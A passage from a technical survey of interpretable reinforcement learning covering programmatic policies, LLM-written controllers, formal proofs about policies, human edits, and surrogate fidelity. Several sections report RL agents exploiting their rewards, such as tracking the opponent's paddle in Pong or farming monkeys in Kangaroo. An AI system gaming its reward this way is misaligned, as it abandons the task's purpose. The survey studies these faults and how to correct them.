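Here x₁ and x₂ are the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle, and x₃ is its angular velocity. The formula is short but hard to read. Its sign term is either 1 or −1, except in the rare case where it is exactly zero, so the cosine term in the formula is either −0.91 or 0.93. The formula therefore works as an if-statement. If x₃ is greater than 1 − exp(x₂)², the torque is −0.91 times the sine of the angle, and otherwise it is 0.93 times the sine.

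By round 56, the search had found a program that resembled the network more closely. It had 121 function calls and arguments, performed only slightly better than the short rule, and was much harder to interpret.

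## Learning or writing the program directly

Researchers have also searched directly for programs that earn reward, without a network to copy. The resulting program is itself the agent, so there is no network to explain. This search is harder than distillation, in which a trained network supplies target actions. Some methods convert programs into vectors and search among those, others use gradients to train a blend of many programs, and more recent ones ask a language model to write the code.

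### Searching a space of programs

In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced LEAPS, which learns a space of programs once and then searches it for each new task. They tested it on Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid with walls and picks up or puts down markers. Karel's language has five actions, five tests such as "front is clear", if-statements and loops. No sketch restricts how programs combine these. Loops let a short program produce a long series of actions, which a decision tree cannot do by itself.

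Program text is hard to search because a small edit can change the behaviour completely, while "repeat twice: move" and "move, move" look different but do the same thing. LEAPS therefore trains one network to encode a program as 256 numbers and another to decode the numbers into a program. It trains them on 35,000 programs generated at random, without a task in mind. The training aims to make the decoded program match the original in both text and behaviour, and to let a third network predict the program's actions from the 256 numbers. Trivedi and colleagues measure how similarly two programs behave by the share of steps before their first difference. Two ten-step programs that agree for six steps and then differ score 0.6, even if their later steps match again.

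For a new task, LEAPS samples a batch of points in this space, decodes each into a program and runs it. It then centres the next batch on the points that earned the most reward. In StairClimber, where the robot has to climb a staircase to a marker, one search settled on this program:

```
while not markers_present:
    turn_right
    move
while right_is_clear:
    turn_left
    move
```

The second loop starts only when the robot is standing on the marker, so it adds nothing. The first loop is harder to follow than it looks. In an open space it would take the robot round a square of four cells and back to its starting point, so the robot can climb only because the stairs block some of its moves. To understand the climb, a reader has to know what the simulator does when a move is blocked, which the program does not specify.

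The maximum score in each of the six tasks is 1. LEAPS averaged 1.00 in StairClimber and Maze, 0.81 in TopOff (adding markers to cells that already have one), 0.45 in FourCorner and Harvester, and 0.18 in CleanHouse. It matched or beat every baseline except in Harvester (collecting a marker from every cell), where an ordinary network scored 0.90. A network that learned to write programs symbol by symbol from reward alone scored much lower than LEAPS, with 0.40 in StairClimber.

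A program can be hard to read even when its language is readable. One middling program for FourCorner contains more than twenty right turns in a row, although every four return the agent to its original direction.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, identified two weaknesses in LEAPS. It has trouble finding programs that are longer or more complex than the random ones it learned from. It also gives a whole program one score, which doesn't show which parts were good. Their successor to LEAPS, HPRL, trains a further network, called a meta-policy, to choose a series of short programs that form the solution when joined end to end. The meta-policy picks a point in the program space, the decoded program runs for at most 100 actions, and the meta-policy then picks again based on the new state. HPRL credits each short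 program with the reward earned while it ran.

Liu and colleagues report that HPRL beat LEAPS and the other baselines by large margins on the same Karel tasks. But the meta-policy receives the state before each choice, so it may choose a different series of programs on a different grid. The joined program then describes only one run, and a reader who wants to know what the agent would do on other grids has to consult the meta-policy, which is a neural network.

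Both methods assume that the learned space is easier to search than the space of programs. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) tested this assumption on Karel with local search, which changes one part of a program at a time and keeps changes that raise the reward. Local search over programs did better than LEAPS and HPRL. Programs that differed by one edit behaved about as similarly as neighbours in the learned spaces, and searches in the learned spaces were more likely to get stuck where no small change helped. Training networks to learn the space therefore doesn't seem to make the search easier.

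### From a blend of programs to one program

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) point out in *DiPRL* that local search discards the record of each episode and keeps only the score, and that it needs a separate method to tune the numbers in a program's conditions. A gradient method can learn from every step of an episode, but it requires a policy that changes smoothly, and adding or removing an if-statement changes a program abruptly.

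π-PRL, which Qiu and Zhu introduced in 2022, gets round this by training many programs at once. In its language, a program is either an action or "if condition, then action, else program", and a condition checks whether a weighted sum of state variables is above zero. During training, each possible structure has a probability, and each condition gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. The agent acts on a weighted average of all the programs. Afterwards, π-PRL keeps the most probable structure, makes its conditions strict and trains it further.

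Suppose this training leaves the delivery robot with two programs: "set off", with probability 0.6, and "if the battery is low, charge; otherwise set off", with probability 0.4. On a low battery, charging was worth 8 and setting off was worth 5, so the blend is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2. Keeping only the more probable program lowers this to 5. Further training can't restore charging, because the remaining program has no condition to tune.

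Hu and colleagues show that the loss depends on the probability of the deleted programs and on how much better they were than the one that remains. For the robot it is 0.4 × (8 − 5) = 1.2. DiPRL reduces the first factor during training by penalising the entropy of the program's structure:

- H = −(sum over all depths d of p_d × log p_d)

Here p_d is the probability of the program with depth d. The entropy H is 0.67 for the robot's 60/40 blend and 0.06 for a 99/1 blend. The deleted probability cannot exceed H, so it is small when H is low. A heavy penalty at the start would commit the agent to a poor program before it had explored better ones, so DiPRL adjusts the penalty automatically during training.

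The table gives average rewards over three runs, and higher is better in every row. The neural network was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Task | Neural network | π-PRL: blend | π-PRL: extracted program | π-PRL: after more training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| MountainCar | −98.6 | −172.5 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
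| Pusher2D | −87.1 | −82.4 | −102.7 | −80.4 | −78.6 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | −657 | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

Extraction reduced performance most in the last two tasks, which involve simulated robots, and more training recovered only part of it. DiPRL avoided the collapse, although its program for Ant CrossMaze still scored less than π-PRL's blend. DiPRL's lead over the network in the robot tasks is weak evidence for programs in general, because plain PPO is known to perform poorly there. In all five simpler tasks that Hu and colleagues tested, the network matched or beat DiPRL.

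For CartPole, DiPRL found a program with a single condition that earned the maximum score of 500:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity
         - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

If the cart is at the centre, nothing is moving and the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right, the sum is −0.16 − 0.66 = −0.82, so the cart moves right, back under the pole. The language has no loops, and Hu and colleagues warn that DiPRL may produce a readable but inferior program for tasks that need loops. They have not yet tested whether people find the programs easier to understand.

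### Programs written by a language model

Language models are trained on a lot of control code, so their first attempt is often a sensible program, which testing can then improve. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write Python policies for LunarLander. They kept a population of ten policies, scored each over ten episodes, and asked the model to modify and combine the better ones.

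After about 200 calls to the model, the best policy was 59 lines long. It divides the descent into three phases. It fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0 at heights above 0.6, faster than 0.5 between 0.6 and 0.2, or faster than 0.2 below that. Anyone reading the code can see that the craft has to slow down as it approaches the ground.

This policy averaged a reward of 143.6 and succeeded in 70% of episodes, where success means a reward of at least 200. A PPO network trained for a million steps averaged 214 and succeeded in 60%. The difference in success rate, which Guo and colleagues present as an advantage of the code, is only one episode if the rates come from ten episodes, as the policy scores do. Their network may also be undertrained, since Hu and colleagues' PPO network averaged 283 on an earlier version of the task.

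Language models are better at choosing a program's structure than its numbers. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the two tasks. A small language model writes a program, and a script replaces each number in it with an adjustable parameter. A separate search then tunes the parameters for 100 rounds by making random changes and keeping the ones that help. The program is scored only after this tuning, and the language model is given two of the best programs when it writes the next one.

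With the same computing time, tuning raised the reward in all five tasks. It rose from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum, from 575 to 755 for catching a ball in a cup, and from 33.8 to 152.5 for making a simulated four-legged robot walk backwards. Bosio and colleagues give no scores for neural networks on these tasks. With its variables renamed, the pendulum program reads:

```
if abs(angle) > pi / 6.512:
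    torque = sign(speed)
else:
    torque = 9.437 * sin(angle) - 2.746 * speed
```

The angle is measured from upright. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so when the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the program pushes it in the direction it is already moving to build up the swing. Closer to upright, the program corrects the lean and slows the pendulum.

Tuning can also make a program misleading. The program for catching the ball checks whether the horizontal distance between the ball and the cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so this condition always holds. Tuning has made the check redundant, but it remains in the program under a comment about refining horizontal movement.

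In the widest test, *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write policies for six Atari games, Flappy Bird and ten simulated robot tasks. In the games, the model writes a policy, receives a record of its play and score, and rewrites it, for up to 20 episodes. One early Pong policy moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. The record showed the paddle arriving late. The next version aimed for the height the ball would reach five steps later and narrowed the tolerance to 4 pixels. The score rose from −8 to +18, out of a possible 21.

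Most revisions were not improvements. Of 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the previous best in the same run, so it was essential to keep the best version.

In all six games, these programs beat PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps. Against networks trained for 20 million steps, they won in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby and lost in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps. However, Ahmed and colleagues report the best episode of each run, which overstates how well a policy usually does if its score varies by chance.

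For the robots, the language model writes a list of features, such as body posture or a periodic timing signal, and a random search fits the weights that turn these features into motor commands. The HalfCheetah policy covered 213 metres in 1,000 steps and earned 3,959. The comparison includes one neural method, CQL, which scored −1.3 in HalfCheetah. This is a very weak baseline, since a network in the distillation results above earned 4,189, though the set-ups may differ.

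In HalfCheetah, the search gave the timing signals small weights, so someone who read only the list of features could wrongly conclude that the robot runs to a fixed rhythm. A good return can also mislead: the Humanoid policy earned 473 even though it typically ended up 0.44 metres behind its starting point, because the task rewards the robot for every step it stays upright.

### What the language model is told

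Counting environment steps leaves out the information the language model starts with. Bosio and colleagues' prompt describes the task. Guo and colleagues' best method adds statistics from earlier episodes, descriptions of failures and hints about the domain. It was compared with two methods that had sparser prompts, and all three used about 45 calls. The best method averaged 66.6, and the other two averaged 9.1 and 6.2.

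Ahmed and colleagues state that their model receives neither the environment's dynamics nor a demonstration. But the game prompt gives the objects' names (such as "ball"), positions, sizes and velocities, and specifies that vertical positions increase downwards. It also includes advice to act on where things are going rather than where they are, which the successful revision in Pong followed.

The model's training data very likely included text about Pong as well. An untrained network starts with no such knowledge, so the gap between 25,000 steps and 20 million reflects prior knowledge as well as the method's efficiency. A reader can follow the finished program wherever it came from. But the reliance on prior knowledge would matter for a new machine that nobody has written about, because the model would have much less of it.

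### How long the program has to be

None of these searches guarantees that a short program exists. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) proves that an optimal program exists for one class of gridworlds and puts an upper limit on its size. Each world in this class is a square divided into straight-sided regions that allow movement only in certain directions, such as right and down. Moves never fail, and the agent must reach a target region in as few moves as possible.

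A program that assigns one direction to each region is not always enough. In one example from Shabadi and colleagues, the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, first to the right and then to the left. They instead use subgoals, an idea they take from a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950. The mouse's circuits stored only the points in a maze where it had to turn. A typical instruction is "from this edge, go to that edge, as close as possible to this corner; if that edge is out of reach, go to another one". The instructions run in a loop until the agent reaches a given edge.

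In another example, the path spirals inwards to a target in the middle. A loop with instructions for four edges covers the whole spiral, and the program would stay the same length if the spiral had more turns.

The proof relies on the fact that a shortest path need never cross itself. If such a path returns to an edge it has already crossed, it must be winding inwards or outwards, so a loop in the program can replace the repeated rounds.

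The theorem assumes a complete map, and the algorithm that builds the program uses that map instead of learning from reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a method such as LEAPS would find the short program. It also depends on a two-dimensional world. In three dimensions, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the target is reachable.

### Whether programs generalise better

Many papers on programmatic policies claim that programs work better than neural networks in situations they were not trained on. One reason to expect this is that a loop that climbs ten steps can also climb a hundred. Trivedi and colleagues took policies learned on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and tested them on grids of 100 × 100. The table shows the average scores on the small and large grids. The first network takes the whole grid as input, whatever its size. The second has a memory and receives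 only the results of the tests in Karel's language, such as "front is clear".

| Task | Network, whole grid | Network, Karel's tests | VIPER tree | LEAPS program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → −0.20 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 0.97 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| TopOff | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0.81 → 0.21 |
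| Harvester | 0.46 → 0.02 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.51 → 0.04 | 0.45 → 0.00 |

LEAPS had a clear advantage in StairClimber and Maze, the two tasks it had solved completely. In FourCorner, the VIPER tree and the network that used Karel's tests transferred just as well. In the last two rows, the programs fail for reasons visible in their text. The TopOff program performs its routine three times, which matches the average number of markers on the small grid. The Harvester program is a fixed list of actions with no loop, so it covers the same short route on a grid of any size.

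Restricting the training data also gives mixed results. When LEAPS searched for a Harvester program using only 5% of the possible marker layouts, the program scored 0.01 on the full range, compared with 0.44 for the VIPER tree. In TopOff, the same restriction lowered LEAPS's score only from 0.81 to 0.67.

Ahmed and colleagues tested three Flappy Bird programs under eight changes to gravity, drag, flap strength, pipe speed or the gap between pipes. All three survived to the time limit under four of the changes, including stronger gravity and a narrower gap. Refitting the numbers in the programs, without changing their structure, restored play under some of the others. It did not work when gravity pointed upwards, because that requires a different program. The test compared the programs only with their refitted versions, so it shows that they are robust but not that they are more robust than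 networks.

The best-known evidence that programs transfer better than networks to new tracks comes from the racing program of Verma and colleagues. On tracks not seen in training, the network crashed every time and the program finished. But the program also used far fewer sensors and drove more slowly, and slower driving makes a crash on an unfamiliar bend less likely for either kind of driver.

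*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examines the experiments of four earlier papers and finds that networks can generalise as well as the programs after simple changes to their training. These changes include using a simpler network, limiting its inputs to the few that the program receives, and changing the reward to favour safer behaviour, such as driving slowly. Much of the programs' advantage in these experiments therefore came from their inputs and rewards.

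Giving a network the program's inputs is not always enough. The second network in the Karel table had them, and its score in Maze still fell from 1.00 to 0.04, so other details of training must matter too. The paper argues that the usual benchmarks are too easy to reveal any advantage programs may have. It proposes tasks that require an algorithmic structure such as a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. A programming language can supply a stack directly, whereas a network would have to learn to imitate one.

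## What a readable policy lets people find, prove and change

Neural networks can often score as well as programs, so the case for programs depends largely on what people can do with the code: check an agent's reasons, prove that its outputs stay within limits, and change a rule without retraining the agent. Most of the evidence comes from Atari games, a racing simulator and small grids, where the policy receives named quantities such as positions instead of images.

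### Watching the wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents called SCoBots to play this and eight other Atari games. SCoBots choose an action in three stages. The first stage lists the objects in the game with their positions, sizes and colours. The second computes relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, using functions that people wrote. The third uses a small neural network that learns to pick actions from these values. VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree.

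With some human guidance, SCoBots scored at least about as well as networks given the screen image, and slightly better in five of the nine games. But when Delfosse and colleagues traced a decision through the tree of an unguided Pong agent, they found that the agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

The researchers then examined the opponent and noticed that the game makes its paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. The correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was above 99%, so an agent could play well by watching the opponent. They suggest that agents prefer to watch the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. This is plausible for networks that see the screen, but less obviously for SCoBots, which got object positions from the game's memory.

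Watching ordinary behaviour would not expose the mistake, just as it would not for the delivery robot that charges because it is evening. The researchers therefore tested the agents in two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing, and in the other it stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

Agents trained on the normal game scored at the level of random play when the opponent was invisible. This was true of the SCoBots and of image-based networks trained with two different algorithms. Hiding the paddle shows only that an agent needs to see it, and an agent that uses the paddle to aim could need that too. But the image-based agent failed even to catch the ball, which aiming does not explain. Keeping the opponent visible but motionless is a cleaner test because it breaks only the correlation. Kohler and colleagues note that many policies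 fail that test too.

Importance maps, a common way of explaining image-based networks, had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision, and they marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a good player. They show which objects matter but not how the network uses them.

To remove the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained agents again. The new agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach, which they could do without seeing the opponent.

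### What reading found and what took an experiment

Reading the Pong tree made the researchers suspicious of the habit, but they needed the altered games to show that it was harmful and that the image-based networks had it too. They tested those networks directly, so they did not have to assume that a fault in a tree is also a fault in a network.

Other faults were easier to see by watching the agent than by reading its rules. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more reward. Agents learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch, and they score fairly high without finishing a level. In Seaquest, the player's submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the agent earns reward for killing enemies and none for collecting a diver.

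Kohler and colleagues ranked the features that INTERPRETER's small trees used in these games, and neither the divers nor the climb to the joey was among the most important. When the researchers watched the agents play, both the networks and the trees fought sharks and monkeys instead. These agents do what their reward encourages, so a reader would have to know the purpose of the game to spot anything wrong in the code.

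People can find a fault just by reading the program when the fault is in its text, as with the right turns that cancel out in LEAPS's FourCorner program.

### Proving properties of the racing program

A test covers the cases that someone tried. A proof can cover every input that meets a stated condition. Verma and colleagues used standard software-checking tools to prove that their acceleration program for the Aalborg track responds smoothly when the engine speed is nearly steady. Let r₀ to r₅ be the last six readings of engine speed, and let a₄ and a₅ be the last two outputs. If the readings changed by less than 0.006 in total, the two outputs differ by less than 0.49:

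- |r₁ − r₀| + |r₂ − r₁| + … + |r₅ − r₄| < 0.006 implies |a₅ − a₄| < 0.49

(The published formula numbers the steps differently; this version follows the explanation that accompanies it.)

The program is short enough to check this by hand. Switching between its two branches changes the output by at most 0.161. A change in engine speed has the greatest effect if all of it comes in the last reading. The controller's three terms then change the output by at most (3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79) × 0.006 = 0.317. The total is 0.478, just under the limit.

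This guarantee covers every sequence of readings that meets the condition, including sequences that never occurred in a race. It needs no assumptions about the car or the track because it only relates the program's outputs to its inputs. For the same reason, it does not show that the car stays on the road. It also stops applying once the engine speed changes by more than 0.006, a small amount on a scale from 0 to 1.

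A second proof shows that if engine speed is between 0 and 1 and track position is between −1 and 1, acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03 and steering stays between −101.08 and 101.08. Verma and colleagues call these bounds "not very useful" in TORCS, because the simulator already cuts off extreme values. Such bounds could matter for a machine that doesn't.

"Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning" also reports a proof for one of its steering programs. If the car's position changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the last two steering outputs should differ by less than 0.11. The two published steering programs do not have this property. If the position has been steady at 0 and then shifts by 0.005, the derivative term alone changes the steering by 49.98 × 0.005 = 0.25 in the Aalborg program and by 0.23 in the other. The published property probably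 contains a slip, since the limit of 101.08 matches the Aalborg program. A reader can find the discrepancy with a calculator, which would be impossible if the policy were a large network.

In 2018, Verma and colleagues knew of no network verifier that they expected to handle their driving network in a reasonable time. The developers of Reluplex, one leading verifier, had tested it on networks at most 300 units wide, and the driving network had three layers of 600 units each.

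### Proving properties of decision trees

Bastani and colleagues proved a different property for each of three trees they made with VIPER. The tree for Atari Pong is robust, meaning that small errors in its inputs do not change its action. A tree for a toy version of Pong never loses. A tree for CartPole is stable, so a pole that starts close enough to upright returns to balance.

Robustness is easy to compute for a tree that tests one number at a time. Such a tree divides the possible states into boxes, one for each leaf, so a computer can measure the distance from a given state to the nearest box with a different action. Suppose the delivery robot charges below 20% battery and otherwise sets off. At 26%, its gauge can be wrong by up to 6 percentage points without changing the decision. At 21%, an error of just over one point can change it.

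Robustness, like the smoothness of the racing program, depends only on the policy. The other two properties also depend on what the actions do, so their proofs need a model of the environment. The toy game's model gives exact rules for how the ball and paddle move and a range of starting positions, and CartPole's gives equations of motion. If a real cart has friction that the equations leave out, the proof does not cover that cart. A readable policy therefore supplies only part of what such a proof requires, and the rest is the kind of knowledge that a causal model contains.

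A policy can also have a proved property and still act for a bad reason. A Pong policy that follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball could be robust to small errors in every input and still fail when the opponent disappears. It could even be proved never to lose, if the proof assumed that the opponent always follows the ball. To rule out this shortcut, someone would first have to think of it and then state a property that excludes it.

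### People editing LEAPS programs

Trivedi and colleagues asked three people to improve programs that LEAPS had found for the simulated robot Karel. The participants could program but had never seen Karel's language or the tasks. For each of three tasks, they received the program with the median reward out of five searches and had 30 minutes to understand and improve it. They could make up to five edits on their first attempt and up to three on their second, where an edit meant adding, removing or changing one statement. The table shows the average rewards, out of a maximum of 1.

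| Task | Original program | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. FourCorner accounts for much of this, because its original reward was so low that a gain of 0.50 counts as 200%. Across the three tasks, the average gain was 0.32 points with three edits and 0.41 with five. Practice may also have improved the results with three edits, since participants had already worked on the same programs.

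The gains come from feedback as well as reading. The editing screen showed the robot carrying out the current program, along with its reward and the best reward so far, so a participant could make progress by trying changes and keeping the ones that helped, as a local search does. The experiment did not compare participants with an automatic search allowed the same number of edits.

One of the edited programs suggests that the participant understood it. The original FourCorner program placed only one marker. The participant added nested loops that make the robot walk nine steps, place a marker and turn, four times over, which raised the reward to 1. Blind changes would be unlikely to produce these loops in just three edits. However, nine steps fit only one grid size, so the robot would miss the corners of a larger grid. The participant also left the useless turns in place, since removing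 them would have used up edits without earning any reward.

### Correcting INTERPRETER's programs

Kohler and colleagues edited INTERPRETER's programs themselves and state no limit on the number of changes. One of their Pong programs has six conditions, and one of the six depends on the opponent's paddle:

```
if ball_x <= 0.05:
    if enemy_y <= 0.25:
        LEFT
    else:
        RIGHT
```

In Pong, these two actions move the paddle down and up. Here the shortcut affects play only when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half of the screen. Kohler and colleagues replaced "enemy_y" with "ball_y". The edited program played the normal game as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped when the opponent stopped moving. The threshold could stay the same, presumably because the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height in ordinary play. Delfosse and colleagues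 had to train a new agent to make a similar correction.

For Seaquest, the researchers added one line at the top of a program with 32 nodes:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The line sends the submarine to the surface to deliver its divers. The agent saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% before the line was added. These figures measure success at the game's purpose, not the reward the agent learned from. Because the new line comes first, it overrides every other rule whenever its condition holds, including any that would dodge a shark.

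INTERPRETER's programs fell short of the network in Tennis, where the players change sides of the net and the best strategy depends on the side. Kohler and colleagues extracted a 32-node program for each side and wrote a single condition that switches between them. The combination did better than one program of either 32 or 64 nodes. The readable form helped them divide the problem, but the distillation algorithm still generated both programs.

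These edits show that small corrections are possible for people who know the method, the game and the fault. There is less evidence about other users. In a survey covering four kinds of Pong policy, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's program the easiest to adjust. But they did not have to adjust anything, and they were told they need not read the policies carefully.

People can also use named quantities to change the reward instead of the program. In Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance between the mother and her joey, and the retrained agents completed the level in all evaluations. Skiing gives the main reward for passing between flags only at the end of a run. With extra rewards for speed and for approaching the flags, SCoBots reached human scores, while image-based networks and unguided SCoBots did worse than random play. Unlike an edit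 to the program, a new reward requires retraining, and the agent may find an unwanted way to earn that reward too.

### Where the named inputs come from

A rule about "ball position" describes how an agent responds to a number, but not how it obtains that number. SCoBots and INTERPRETER both use OCAtari, software that reads object positions from the game's memory with almost no errors. An agent with a camera would first need a neural network to find the ball, and that network would be as hard to interpret as any other.

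A fault could then move from the policy to the detector. Suppose a detector learns from images in which the ball flickers, and estimates the ball's height from the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is missing. The program would contain only "ball_y", and a reader would find nothing wrong with it. Deleting the opponent from the program's inputs would not remove the shortcut, because the detector would still use the opponent's paddle. To expose the shortcut, someone would have to hide the opponent from the whole agent, including the detector.

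Proofs have the same limit. A proof that a policy tolerates an error of two pixels is useful only if the detector is accurate to within two pixels, and nobody can establish the detector's accuracy from the program.

Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector by hiding objects 5% of the time and adding random errors with a standard deviation of three pixels. Agents trained with this noise learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents chose actions with a neural network, so the result does not show that decision trees would work equally well with noisy detection. They also cite earlier work in which performance dropped when detectors trained without labels replaced OCAtari after training.

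Some inputs may be missing. In Seaquest, a policy cannot respond to the submarine's oxygen level if it isn't in the list of features. In MsPacman, an object detector may treat the walls of the maze as background, although the agent needs them to find its way. A reader who knows the game may notice that a program doesn't use oxygen, but cannot tell from the code whether the agent ignored the information or never had it.

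The choice of relations also matters. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the computed relations and kept only the properties of individual objects, the decision trees got worse in six of the nine games. The neural versions got noticeably worse in only one, because a network can work out distances itself. The shortcut was easy to see in the Pong tree partly because someone had included vertical distance among the relations. Without it, the same shortcut could have been spread over many separate tests of the two paddles' heights.

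Knowing which inputs a program uses also lets people test what happens when those inputs fail. Verma and colleagues knew from the code that their racing programs relied on engine speed and track position, so they blocked those two sensors at random. The table shows how many metres each driver covered before crashing.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1, 50% blocked | CG-Speedway-1, 90% blocked | Aalborg, 50% blocked | Aalborg, 90% blocked |
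|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 21 | 17 | 71 | 20 |
| Program | 1,976 | 200 | 1,477 | 287 |

The program got much further than the network, even though the researchers had attacked the sensors the program depends on and the network still had 27 other sensors. Nobody could have predicted this from the code alone. The program's slower driving may also have helped, but the researchers did not test this.

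## Whether the explanation describes the agent

People can prove things about a program and edit it, but if a neural network still makes the decisions, what they learn this way applies to the agent only as far as the program matches the network. Causal explanations may not describe the agent well either, because most of a causal model describes the agent's surroundings.

### An agent that builds by the clock

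In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues object to their own method on the grounds that the equations in an action influence model describe the environment rather than the agent's policy. An answer based on these equations explains why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it.

To see how much these can differ, consider the StarCraft II state from their supply-depot example, with one depot, two barracks and 22 units, and suppose the game is in its tenth minute. One agent builds a depot if it has fewer than three, and otherwise a barracks. A second agent ignores how many depots it has, and builds a depot in every fifth minute and a barracks in all the others. Suppose also that in ordinary games depots run short in exactly the minutes when the second agent builds one. Both agents now build a depot, and a user asks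 each of them why.

The program that produces the answer uses only the graph and the current state, which are the same for both agents, so the answer is the same. For "why not a barracks?", the program also uses the fitted equations, but these estimate what each action does to the game, which doesn't depend on why the agent takes it. With similar data, the program would give the same contrast between one depot and three for both agents, and for an agent that chose its actions at random.

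Even if everything in the answer is true of the game, the answer misleads a user who draws a conclusion about the agent, for example that it will stop building depots once it has three. One defence is that training rewards good actions, so a trained agent will usually respond to whatever makes an action good. This is most plausible when the agent is working well, but people often want an explanation because the agent has done something odd.

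### How far the surrogate tree helps

The distal model's decision tree is trained on the agent's choices, so it can in principle learn the clock rule. If game time is not among its variables, the tree has to use a stand-in, such as the number of depots. If game time is included, a condition on the clock and a condition on depots fit the records of ordinary play equally well, and the algorithm has no good basis for choosing between them. Even if it chooses the clock condition, the causal filter deletes it, as it would delete the delivery robot's evening rule.

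The tree also learns from steps stored throughout training, when the policy was still changing. It therefore imitates a mixture of the agent's past and present policies, and one of its conditions may reflect behavior the agent has since dropped. Madumal and colleagues measured accuracy on play after training, so the published figure includes any resulting errors, but an average over all steps cannot show which conditions are out of date.

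### What the share of matching actions leaves out

In StarCraft II, the tree predicted 97.36% of the agent's actions. If errors were independent, the chance of a 100-step run without any disagreement would be:

- 0.9736¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07

Only about 7% of such runs would match throughout, and the average run would contain 2.6 disagreements. In LunarLander, where the tree predicted 72.8% of actions, the chance of ten steps in a row without a disagreement would be about 4%.

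Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. At the StarCraft rate, 100 runs of 100 steps contain 264 disagreements. If all 264 fell in ten runs, the tree would match the agent perfectly in the other 90, which would be reassuring unless those ten runs were the ones that mattered.

The tree's errors may well be concentrated in dangerous states. A competent agent avoids these states, so its records contain few of them, and getting them right barely improves the tree's score if every error counts equally. A tree with at most four leaves has to use its few conditions for common situations. If enemy ambushes took up 2% of all steps, the tree could be wrong in every one of them and still score up to 98%. VIPER addresses this problem by giving more weight to states where a wrong action does more harm.

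Which states to count depends on what the surrogate is for. If the surrogate only explains an agent that stays in control, the states the agent visits are a natural choice. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ran trained agents for 1,000 episodes in each environment and fitted surrogates to every state the agents visited. A surrogate that takes control also needs data from the states it reaches itself, which DAgger collects. When Kohler and colleagues compared distillation methods in classic control and simulated robot tasks, leaving those states out produced worse policies. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) collects these extra states even for a tree that serves only as an explanation.

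A high score can also be trivial. One of the MsPacman agents that Qian and colleagues trained took the same action throughout the recorded episodes. The rule "always take that action" matches the agent's actions in every visited state but doesn't show what would make it act differently. Rules that cover only some states can also look accurate because they leave out the hard ones. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) therefore measures both an explanation's accuracy on recorded actions and the share of states it fails to cover.

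### Matching returns and matching runs

Two agents can earn the same return while acting differently, as when two delivery robots go round a block in opposite directions and never make the same turn. *ORCAID* (2026) reports agreement on return and on actions separately for its rule-based surrogates. It measures the first by the ratio of the surrogate's reward to the original policy's, and the second by the squared error between their actions.

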